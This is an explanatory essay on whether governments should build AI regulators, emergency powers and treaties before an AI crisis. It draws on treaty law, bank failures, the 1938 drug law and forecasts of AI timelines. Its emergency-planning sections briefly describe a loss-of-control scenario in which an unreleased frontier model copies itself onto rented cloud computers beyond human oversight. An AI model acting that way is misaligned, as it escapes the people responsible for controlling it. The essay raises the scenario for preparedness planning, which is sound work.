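# Building AI regulation and treaties before an emergency: the case for acting early

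## What it means to prepare for an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event involving artificial intelligence that threatens serious harm and requires government decisions within hours to weeks. Preparing for one means putting in place, in advance, what governments will need to act: people who understand the technology, information about how companies are using it, legal powers to step in, and agreements with other governments. Governments can do this now, though they have to guess what the emergency will look like, or wait until after a disaster, when they will know what they lack and have the political will to get it.

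The time limit in this definition matters. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the US federal government's readiness only for "time-sensitive" threats, which excludes much of what worries people about AI. Job losses, for example, may end up doing more harm than any single incident, but a parliament has months to debate them. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* uses a looser definition, which covers any threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). That definition would include some incidents that a police force could handle on its own. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency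 response.

### Three kinds of emergency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into the overlapping categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. AI emergencies fall into much the same categories.

In deliberate misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), added that investigations were still under way. Even if the tools are new, an attack like this has a culprit, and states already have police, intelligence agencies and cyber defenders to deal with culprits.

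Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Preparing for such an event means working out who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would have to consult, and what law would let it cut off the computers or order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing such an event but very little on what to do once it has begun.

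The remaining kind of emergency is the failure of systems that many others depend on. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) imagine the major AI providers failing simultaneously and taking banking, healthcare and food distribution down with them. This could happen without anyone intending it or any model misbehaving. On 2 December 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Narayan had cyberattacks in mind, but a second account helps just as much when the first bank's systems fail by accident.

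One kind of AI emergency can turn into another. An attack on a large AI provider would begin as misuse and spread as a failure of shared systems. If a payment network stopped working, officials might not know for days whether the cause was a criminal, an AI model outside human control or a bad software update.

### Rules, capacity and agreements

People who argue about "regulating AI" often run together three things that a government can have separately.

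Rules that restrict developers apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. They include bans, licences, mandatory tests and lighter duties such as reporting AI incidents, which the European Union, California and New York require. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warns that "reporting is not response", because a report does little good unless whoever receives it can understand it and has the authority to act.

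Regulatory capacity is the staff, information, money, equipment and legal powers that let a government understand a technology and act on it. A state can build much of it without restricting anyone. For example, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. A government can also have some of these parts and lack others. Britain has had expert testers since November 2023, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the testers have no legal power to make companies share their models and rely on goodwill.

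Those testers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The US federal government's AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

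Lead time is the time between deciding to build an institution or rule and having it ready to do its job. If that is longer than the emergency, the work has to start beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 actions a government might need to take in an AI crisis and rated some of them against a set of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not act in time unless it had prepared. The prospects were somewhat better in biological and cyber emergencies, because existing institutions could do part of the work, and worse in loss of control. The team rated only 13 of the 65 actions, did the rating itself, and rated each action at most twice, so the pattern is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

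The case for waiting depends on focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that draw public attention to a problem and make new policy possible. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was a small-scale example. The British government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which set tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and required them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After the attack, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should also cover government services. The bill gave ministers something to amend within days, but its drafters had not settled whether it should protect the kind of service the attackers hit.

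Some arrangements fall between a rule and a capacity. One is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that brings a duty or power into effect when it is met. Several frontier developers have adopted voluntary triggers known as if-then commitments, under which the company applies specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. A government could hold an emergency power on the same terms and leave it unused for years. The difficulty is establishing that the condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish substantially different thresholds and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

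States face the same difficulty with verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. International agreements matter because a government's powers mostly end at its borders, while a model trained in one country can do damage in any other. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding limits on frontier AI are close to impossible while the United States and China both put national advantage first. They still recommend an off-the-shelf treaty, drafted in advance so that states can adopt it quickly when politics allows.

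### How a treaty comes to bind

How quickly a treaty can bind a state depends on a series of legal steps, and a state can stop at any of them. Delegates first negotiate a text, then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. At an international conference, adoption normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

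The state next signs the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to it, but the signatory must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. The interval between signature and ratification is meant to give a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs.

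Finally, the treaty enters into force, commonly once a set number of states have consented. Some treaties also require consent from particular states or add a waiting period. Even then, the treaty binds only the states that consented.

A treaty can take many years to enter into force, even after its text is agreed. States drew up the main convention on the law of treaties in 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties involving international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. Neither subject was urgent, so these dates are weak evidence of how fast frightened governments can move. Drafting a treaty in advance shortens the negotiation, but ratification still depends on each country's domestic politics. States can partly get around this delay by agreeing to apply a treaty, or part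 of it, provisionally before it enters into force.

Governments can also save time by splitting the agreement. They first agree a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and creates a forum, and leave specific limits to later agreements called protocols. To protect the ozone layer, states agreed the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which contains the substantive obligations, in 1987. The United Nations credits this method with simplifying and speeding up treaty-making. The risk is that governments take credit for the convention and never agree a protocol.

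Whether an international document is legally binding depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. Some "declarations" are treaties, while others only state aspirations. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The name alone does not establish whether the compact would be binding.

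### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is moving faster than any of these procedures. On 2 December Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks, that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Restricting the leading companies would delay the spread of such abilities only briefly. AISI has found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Companies are meanwhile using AI to build their next models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without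 human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that no reliable evidence shows present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, though they described themselves as highly uncertain (main passages carried in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, and conceded that the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027 to act.

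### What past cases can and cannot show

No government has yet been through a catastrophic AI emergency, so most of the evidence about preparing early has to come from bank failures, a pandemic, nuclear accidents, and arms control. A case is informative to the extent that one can establish what was in place before the shock, how it performed, what people had to improvise, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

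A government can plan for a type of emergency and still be unprepared for the one that occurs. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so on paper Britain had prepared for a pandemic. But the planners had not anticipated a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. When people have to improvise, it shows what their preparation didn't cover. Improvisation can also support the case for waiting, if the improvised measures worked about as well as anything people could have planned.

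The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe the answer, but comparing places that prepared with places that did little can help. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent enormous sums repairing computers that might misread the new date, and few problems followed. Places that had made little effort also had few problems, so much of the spending was probably unnecessary.

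Prevented disasters also leave little trace, whereas catastrophes produce inquiries, archives and memoirs. This biases the sample of cases before anyone compares them. When prevention works, the money spent on it looks wasteful. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes how the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. For example, hardly anyone credits the Montreal Protocol for the skin cancers it prevented.

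Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely emerge through foresight alone. Their three main case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. Chatham House acknowledges that the chapter is not a comprehensive audit, but adding more crises would not solve the problem, because a list of famous crises overrepresents failures of preparation and cannot show how often foresight worked.

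Some quiet years followed good preparation and others followed preparation against a threat that was never coming, and the two look the same from outside, so the quiet can't simply be credited to foresight. Treaties that states signed before any disaster, such as those on outer space and biological weapons, add some of the missing cases to the sample. The fourth question is hardest to answer for these treaties, because a treaty that no shock has tested may have prevented one or may never have been needed.

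## The argument for acting early, and the argument for waiting

The case for preparing now rests on four premises:

1. Governments need years to build regulatory capacity.
2. AI could become dangerous in less time than that.
3. In an emergency, officials have too little time to design anything complicated.
4. They therefore use the staff, laws and draft texts they already have.

If all four hold, a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start building will start too late. You can accept this without knowing what the emergency will be, or even thinking one is likely. But what the government builds has to be useful in the emergency that actually comes, and most of the objections are about whether it would be.

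### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it well later. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, start from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to manage them. The third is that some government oversight is inevitable, because the systems would have military as well as civilian uses. The fourth is that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait for the systems to arrive.

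Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. They say too little about the last, given how much depends on it. They write that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers all take years, but they don't measure how many. Britain's experience with UK AISI suggests that funding can bring in staff quickly, while legal powers take longer.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical mainly because it would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of making a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution go better. That reasoning works only for measures that risk nothing but money. A programme with a small chance of helping may also have a small chance of doing harm, which is why they rule out anything that would hold back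 innovation much.

Many of their measures are meant to gather and share information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive material, such as test results, privately to a government agency. Reporting can take very little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed but never completed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether each company's policies were adequate and whether the company followed them. The law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law, since releasing a dangerous model often isn't illegal. Agencies would also set up secure ways to share what they learn with each other and with allied governments.

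Under other proposed measures, the US Congress would give CAISI a legal basis, a wider mandate and more money. Governments would hire more experts than their daily work requires, and the United States could keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Officials would also write security standards to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a government can't control a model that a foreign spy has copied.

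Where governments do write rules, Winter and Bullock want them to be conditional or easy to update, and they want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers. They also oppose blocking state AI laws before a federal law exists to replace them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

One worry is that regulators with new tools will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock call this worry legitimate. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that testing models or hiring engineers gives an overeager official little to misuse. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise the new powers won't be abused, but thinks companies still have reason to want capable regulators, because a government that understands the industry can target the actual problem if the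 public suddenly demands regulation.

Flexible rules also raise a problem of democratic legitimacy. A US agency that skips the usual public comment period can respond faster, but it hears from fewer people. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against public input. They think an unprepared government is the greater danger to democracy, because it may rush into something like a secret, state-run crash programme to build advanced AI.

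Winter and Bullock take the abuse of power even more seriously. They think the US Department of War appeared to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the AI company Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, a government might badly need these powers to shut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model. Because of the risk of abuse, Winter and Bullock leave a large expansion of emergency powers out of their programme. They suggest instead that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Some people would leave oversight to private bodies. Winter and Bullock reply that somebody has to license those bodies, and that a group of companies can't force a defector to comply.

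Leaving out emergency powers makes the programme safer but leaves a gap, because good information does not by itself entitle anyone to shut down a model in an emergency. A legislature could fill part of that gap with a narrow power that applies only when a set condition is met. Winter and Bullock favour conditional rules in general, but they don't draft one for this purpose.

### Knowing too little, then changing too late

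David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that governments can easily control a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. People who want to wait tend to stress how little is known about the harms, while people who want to act early stress how slow and expensive control will be later.

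According to an essay on AI governance in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible than in better forecasting. Radical optionality is largely that approach applied to AI, and it has the same weakness. As the essay points out, some decisions can't be reversed. Once a company has published a model's weights, for example, no regulator can collect all the copies.

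Rules can be hard to reverse too. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. They also believe regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. They offer no calculation for this, but the harm from a bad rule can clearly far exceed the salaries of the people who enforce it.

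Their AI example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it understates what DeepSeek spent. SB 1047 would still have covered the biggest American developers, but it would not have covered a newcomer near the frontier, and changing the threshold would have required another bill.

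An earlier version of SB 1047 let a regulator update the definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Companies want to know in advance what a law covers, and they can't if officials can revise the definition as AI changes.

### Why governments may not sign early

Another obstacle to treaties is that the governments whose signatures matter most may not want one. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that this makes meaningful preventive agreements "nearly impossible". The United States builds most frontier models and can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other countries. Both the United States and China guard their best models as strategic assets, and verification could expose the weights or the training process to outsiders.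 Other countries have little to bargain with, and the two leaders may suspect them of trying to catch up.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. As evidence, Leicht points to the muted reaction when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. He thinks countries that understood the stakes would have fought over their places. Governments may also have reacted mildly because they guessed that the scheme wouldn't last, and the next administration did scrap it.

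Even a well-designed proposal could fail during negotiations. Diplomats might begin with deepfakes and copyright, then find halfway through that their leaders cared about weapons. Leicht says something like this happened to the EU AI Act. It began as technical legislation about consumer markets, but when AI became politically important, national leaders reopened compromises officials had already settled, and the act nearly failed. It eventually passed, but among governments that already shared a market and institutions.

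Leicht expects international agreements on AI to be narrow reactions to events. He compares them to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. His closest model is the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States, China and Russia all supported. That deal is weaker evidence for improvisation than it looks, because negotiators spent about two years on it and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checked Iran's compliance, had existed since 1957.

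Leicht largely agrees about preparation with the people he criticises. He wants workable proposals "in the drawer", short enough for leaders to adopt at a summit in the middle of the night and modular enough for them to adopt only part. He also wants likely mediators, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, to learn about AI before they are needed. He fears that without such work there will be a repeat of the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined their experts because the public wanted Germany punished.

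### What a crisis makes possible

Wilkinson and colleagues also think that rapid progress may have to wait until inaction becomes too costly to ignore. But they don't think any large disaster will do. The response to the financial crisis of 2008 succeeded, in their view, because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm fell on all the major economies.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- Experts understood what had gone wrong.
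- A few bodies had enough authority to act quickly.

People still disagree about whether the resulting financial laws were any good. COVID-19 was as urgent and did at least as much harm, but governments argued over its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no power to make them cooperate.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 met the conditions in Britain but not internationally. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate a response, and Britain reorganised its handling of cyber crises afterwards. But its preparation was patchy. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Little changed internationally, because no institution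 had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

Governments can establish institutions and authority in advance, but they can't ensure that an AI disaster will hurt every major power equally or that everyone will agree on its cause. If an AI-assisted attack crippled American banks and Washington suspected Beijing, the shock might well make an agreement harder to reach. Waiting for a crisis therefore relies on the right kind of crisis happening and on institutions being ready for it.

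In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a brief "policy window", and it usually takes a determined advocate to join them. Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied the "focusing events", such as disasters, that can open such a window. Because the public and officials learn of a sudden disaster at about the same time, officials can't easily contain the issue before outside groups take it up. Birkland found that American earthquakes led to more policy change than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers were organised and knew what they wanted.

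The US drug law of 1938 shows what a bill drafted before a disaster can achieve and what it can leave out. The 1906 law then in force banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require safety testing. Reformers brought a stronger bill to Congress in 1933, but it stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because its name, "Elixir Sulfanilamide", wrongly implied that it contained alcohol, but inspectors recovered most of the roughly 240 gallons made. President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938.

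Congress moved quickly because it already had a bill, and because that bill was broad, the law also covered cosmetics and medical devices, which had nothing to do with the poisonings. But the 1933 bill lacked the provision that became most important, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that after the disaster. Without the earlier draft, they would probably still have passed a law on untested drugs, but a narrower one. If they had passed the original bill in 1933, they might have ended up with the weaker law and seen no need to revisit it until people died.

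*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could prepare for an AI crisis, gives more recent cases. A US commission published more than 80 recommendations on cyber security nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew on them heavily for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

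These cases support the premise that officials use what already exists, but less strongly than they seem to. Washington produces so many proposals that almost any crisis law will have a precursor among them. A better test would include crises for which nobody had a draft, to see whether the response was slower or worse. As the PATRIOT Act shows, a ready proposal may also be something an agency already wanted, whether or not it suits the emergency.

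### Why governments prepare too little

Voters give governments little credit for preparing, which gives governments a bad reason to wait, alongside any good ones. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. Politicians who respond to such voters will spend too little before a disaster and too much after it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, US relief spending grew 13-fold in the years after 1988 while preparedness spending stayed flat.

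The study can't show what voters were thinking. They may have valued preparedness but never noticed it, since a cheque after a flood is easier to see than a drainage project before one. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In survey research, people living in fire-prone or hurricane-prone parts of the United States were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who faced fewer disasters. This gives some reason to doubt that a first AI disaster would teach the public to support preparation for the next.

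The 15-to-1 return should not be applied to AI. Floods and storms recur often enough for researchers to compare places that spent more with places that spent less, but AI emergencies have no such record. The electoral incentive probably does apply, because a minister who funds an AI testing laboratory has little to show for it if nothing goes wrong.

### A worked example

The choice can be reduced to five numbers. The ones used here are invented, and serve only to show which of them matter most.

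Suppose a government needs three years to build an AI regulator. If it waits for clear evidence of danger before starting, there is a 10% chance that an emergency strikes within those three years. The emergency would cost £100 billion if the government were unprepared and £60 billion if it were prepared. Building the regulator costs £1 billion. There is also the cost of a poor fit, meaning the harm done by preparations that turn out wrong for the AI that actually arrives, such as rules that delay useful products and prevent nothing. Building early is worthwhile if

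*p* × (*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *C* + *F*

where *p* is the probability of the emergency, *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the losses without and with preparation, *C* is the cost of building and *F* is the expected cost of a poor fit. The left-hand side comes to 10% of £40 billion, or £4 billion.

Suppose building capacity and passing binding rules each have a 20% chance of fitting badly. Suppose also that a bad fit costs £2.5 billion for capacity, since staff with the wrong skills can retrain, but £25 billion for binding rules, since a licensing law may stay in force for years after it has stopped making sense.

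| | Staff, testing and reporting | Licences for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving in an emergency | £4bn | £4bn |
| Cost of building | £1bn | £1bn |
| Expected cost of a poor fit | £0.5bn | £5bn |
| Net result | £2.5bn gain | £2bn loss |

On these numbers, building early stops being worthwhile once the expected cost of a poor fit passes £3 billion. The case for capacity is much less sensitive to the other costs and probabilities. The probability of an emergency could fall to just under 4%, or the price of building could rise to £3.5 billion, before waiting became the better choice.

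Capacity may still not be worth its cost if it doesn't help much. Suppose the staff had planned for the wrong emergency, as Britain did before COVID-19, and reduced the loss by only £10 billion. The expected saving would then be £1 billion, less than the £1.5 billion cost.

The table also puts licences at a disadvantage by assuming that they only make an emergency less severe. If they halved the chance of an emergency, the expected saving would rise to £7 billion and licences would come out £1 billion ahead of doing nothing, though still behind capacity. People who favour strict rules generally believe that such rules make an emergency less likely, or that the possible loss is far greater than £100 billion. Winter and Bullock also assume enormous stakes, so they give little weight to the cost of building capacity and a great deal to the risk of a badly fitting rule.

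### How much time is left

The example assumes that a government which starts now will finish in time. Two estimates from November 2026 make that doubtful.

One comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and dropping to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,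 according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The other estimate builds on METR's and comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Unless someone deliberately slows development substantially, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

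Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their own model had put the chance of progress being as fast by November as METR's figures imply at under 4%. Forecasters who revise their views this quickly may be responding sensibly to new evidence, but they may have to revise them again. One of their simpler projections gives mid-2028 instead. A superhuman AI researcher is also a capability, and it might not lead to an emergency.

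The same evidence has already been used to test a trigger. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of progress, and the company said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet it. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The trigger worked in that Anthropic declared it met, but the company was judging itself, largely on evidence the public couldn't see.

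Most of the lead times look too long if the forecast of 2027 is right. American reformers needed five years to get their drug law, and the cyber commission's ideas took about two years to become a reporting law, even though a major hack added pressure. Work of that kind fits within Winter and Bullock's ten-year horizon. In one year, governments could still hire staff, set up emergency contacts, run practice exercises and prepare draft texts.

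Shorter timelines do not always favour waiting, because they make an emergency more likely as well as reducing the chance of being ready for it. In the worked example, if the government had only a one-in-four chance of finishing its regulator in time, the expected saving would fall from £4 billion to £1 billion and building it would no longer pay for itself. If the probability of an emergency also rose from 10% to 30%, the saving would be £3 billion and building would pay for itself again. Rather than race to meet a shorter deadline, Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry, and for an international agreement to follow.

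## Bank failures from 2007 to 2023

Bank failures since 2007 are close to an experiment on whether preparation helps. When the financial crisis began that year, the United States had a resolution regime, a set of legal powers for winding up a failing bank quickly, and Britain had none. The American powers covered ordinary banks but not investment banks or insurers, so officials in the same country faced the same panic with powers over some firms but not others. Britain acquired emergency powers in February 2008, which allows a comparison of the same Treasury with and without them. These comparisons are imperfect because the banks differed in size and health, and the later failures happened in a worse market.

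### Closing a bank over a weekend

When an ordinary company can't pay its debts, its creditors wait while an administrator sells what is left. A bank's creditors include its depositors, who need their money for rent and wages. If they expect to wait, they will rush to withdraw it, and customers of other banks may do the same. A resolution regime lets a public authority move the deposits somewhere safe before the panic spreads, without the shareholders' approval.

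In the United States this job falls to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. As the FDIC explains in *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a closure normally goes like this:

1. The FDIC quietly invites healthy banks to bid. Bids usually arrive about a week before the closure.
2. On the chosen day, often a Friday, the authority that licensed the bank revokes its charter, closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC now controls everything the bank owns and owes.
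3. The FDIC immediately transfers the deposits, and whichever assets the buyer wants, to the buyer. Customers can use their accounts as before.
4. The FDIC sells whatever remains and pays the other creditors as money comes in. Shareholders usually get nothing.

If a buyer takes on $100 million of deposits but only $93 million worth of loans, it will want about $7 million from the FDIC to cover the gap. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. If nobody makes an acceptable bid, the FDIC pays the insured depositors itself, usually by posting cheques the following Monday or Tuesday. If it hasn't had time to find a buyer, it can run a temporary "bridge bank" while it looks for one.

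The law also generally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling below a critical level, so they can't keep postponing the decision in the hope that the bank recovers.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, raised more than 70% of its money from financial markets rather than savers. In August 2007 those markets largely stopped lending. On 14 September the bank announced that the Bank of England would give it an emergency loan. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion within days. The Treasury stopped the queues on 17 September by promising to guarantee deposits, but still had to decide what to do with the bank.

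The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that the government had no good options. Ordinary insolvency would have locked depositors out of their savings for months and cost taxpayers an estimated £2–10 billion. Northern Rock couldn't repay everyone and close, because its staff closed accounts by hand. The company estimated that this would take as long as 10 to 12 weeks and that a quarter of the payments would probably contain errors. The government couldn't nationalise the bank either, since no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one.

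The Treasury backed Northern Rock's search for a buyer, which went on for five months. During that time, the bank kept offering mortgages of up to 125% of a home's value while taxpayers guaranteed its debts. The Treasury's financial stability team had only 17 people when the crisis began, and three people led the work on Northern Rock in under a year. Parliament finally passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act in February 2008, and the government took over the bank on 22 February.

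Officials had known about the gap for years. In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator rehearsed the failure of a large institution and found that they had barely considered who would wind up an insolvent one, or how. In 2005 they concluded that the law left them a choice between a bailout and a disorderly collapse. The Treasury did not make closing the gap a priority while the economy was doing well. In May 2007 the three bodies agreed to write a consultation paper, but the first discussion document did not come out until October, after the run.

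Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage bank, failed in September 2008, by which time the Treasury had the new act. The regulator declared on Saturday 27 September that the bank could no longer take deposits, and by Monday the Treasury had sold its branches and savings accounts to Abbey National and nationalised the rest. The National Audit Office calls the legal powers "crucial" to this speed. The new law probably explains much of the difference from Northern Rock, but officials had also been watching Bradford & Bingley for months, had learned from the earlier failure, and could draw on the deposit insurance scheme.

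With the same powers in 2007, the Treasury could have taken control of Northern Rock in days. It might still have had to lend the bank large sums, because buyers couldn't raise money either. In *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc*, the National Audit Office later put the eventual net cost to taxpayers at perhaps £2 billion. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee thought the Treasury's slow response had made losses almost inevitable (Johnstone 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*). Neither finding shows how much of the £2 billion a faster takeover would have saved.

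### The limits of the American powers

From 1999 the FDIC rehearsed the failure of large banks, and later it trained employees to switch jobs in a crisis and arranged to rehire retired staff quickly. But it had also cut its workforce when few banks were failing, knowing this might leave it short of people if many failed at once. It accepted that risk because such a crisis seemed remote.

IndyMac, a California savings bank with $30 billion in assets, failed suddenly in July 2008, before the FDIC could find a buyer. The FDIC kept it open as a temporary bank. About 30,000 customers had deposits that might exceed the insured limit, and the FDIC couldn't work out over the weekend which of them were fully covered, so it held back some of their money. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion in two weeks. IndyMac cost the insurance fund $12.4 billion, more than any earlier failure.

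Washington Mutual was ten times larger, but when regulators closed it on 25 September, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day at no cost to the fund. Preparation helped, but so did a willing buyer and the bank's better condition. Its equity was 7.9% of its assets, whereas other banks that failed in the crisis typically had less than 2%. Washington Mutual's bondholders lost heavily, however, and Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later argued that this helped start the run on Wachovia, another large bank.

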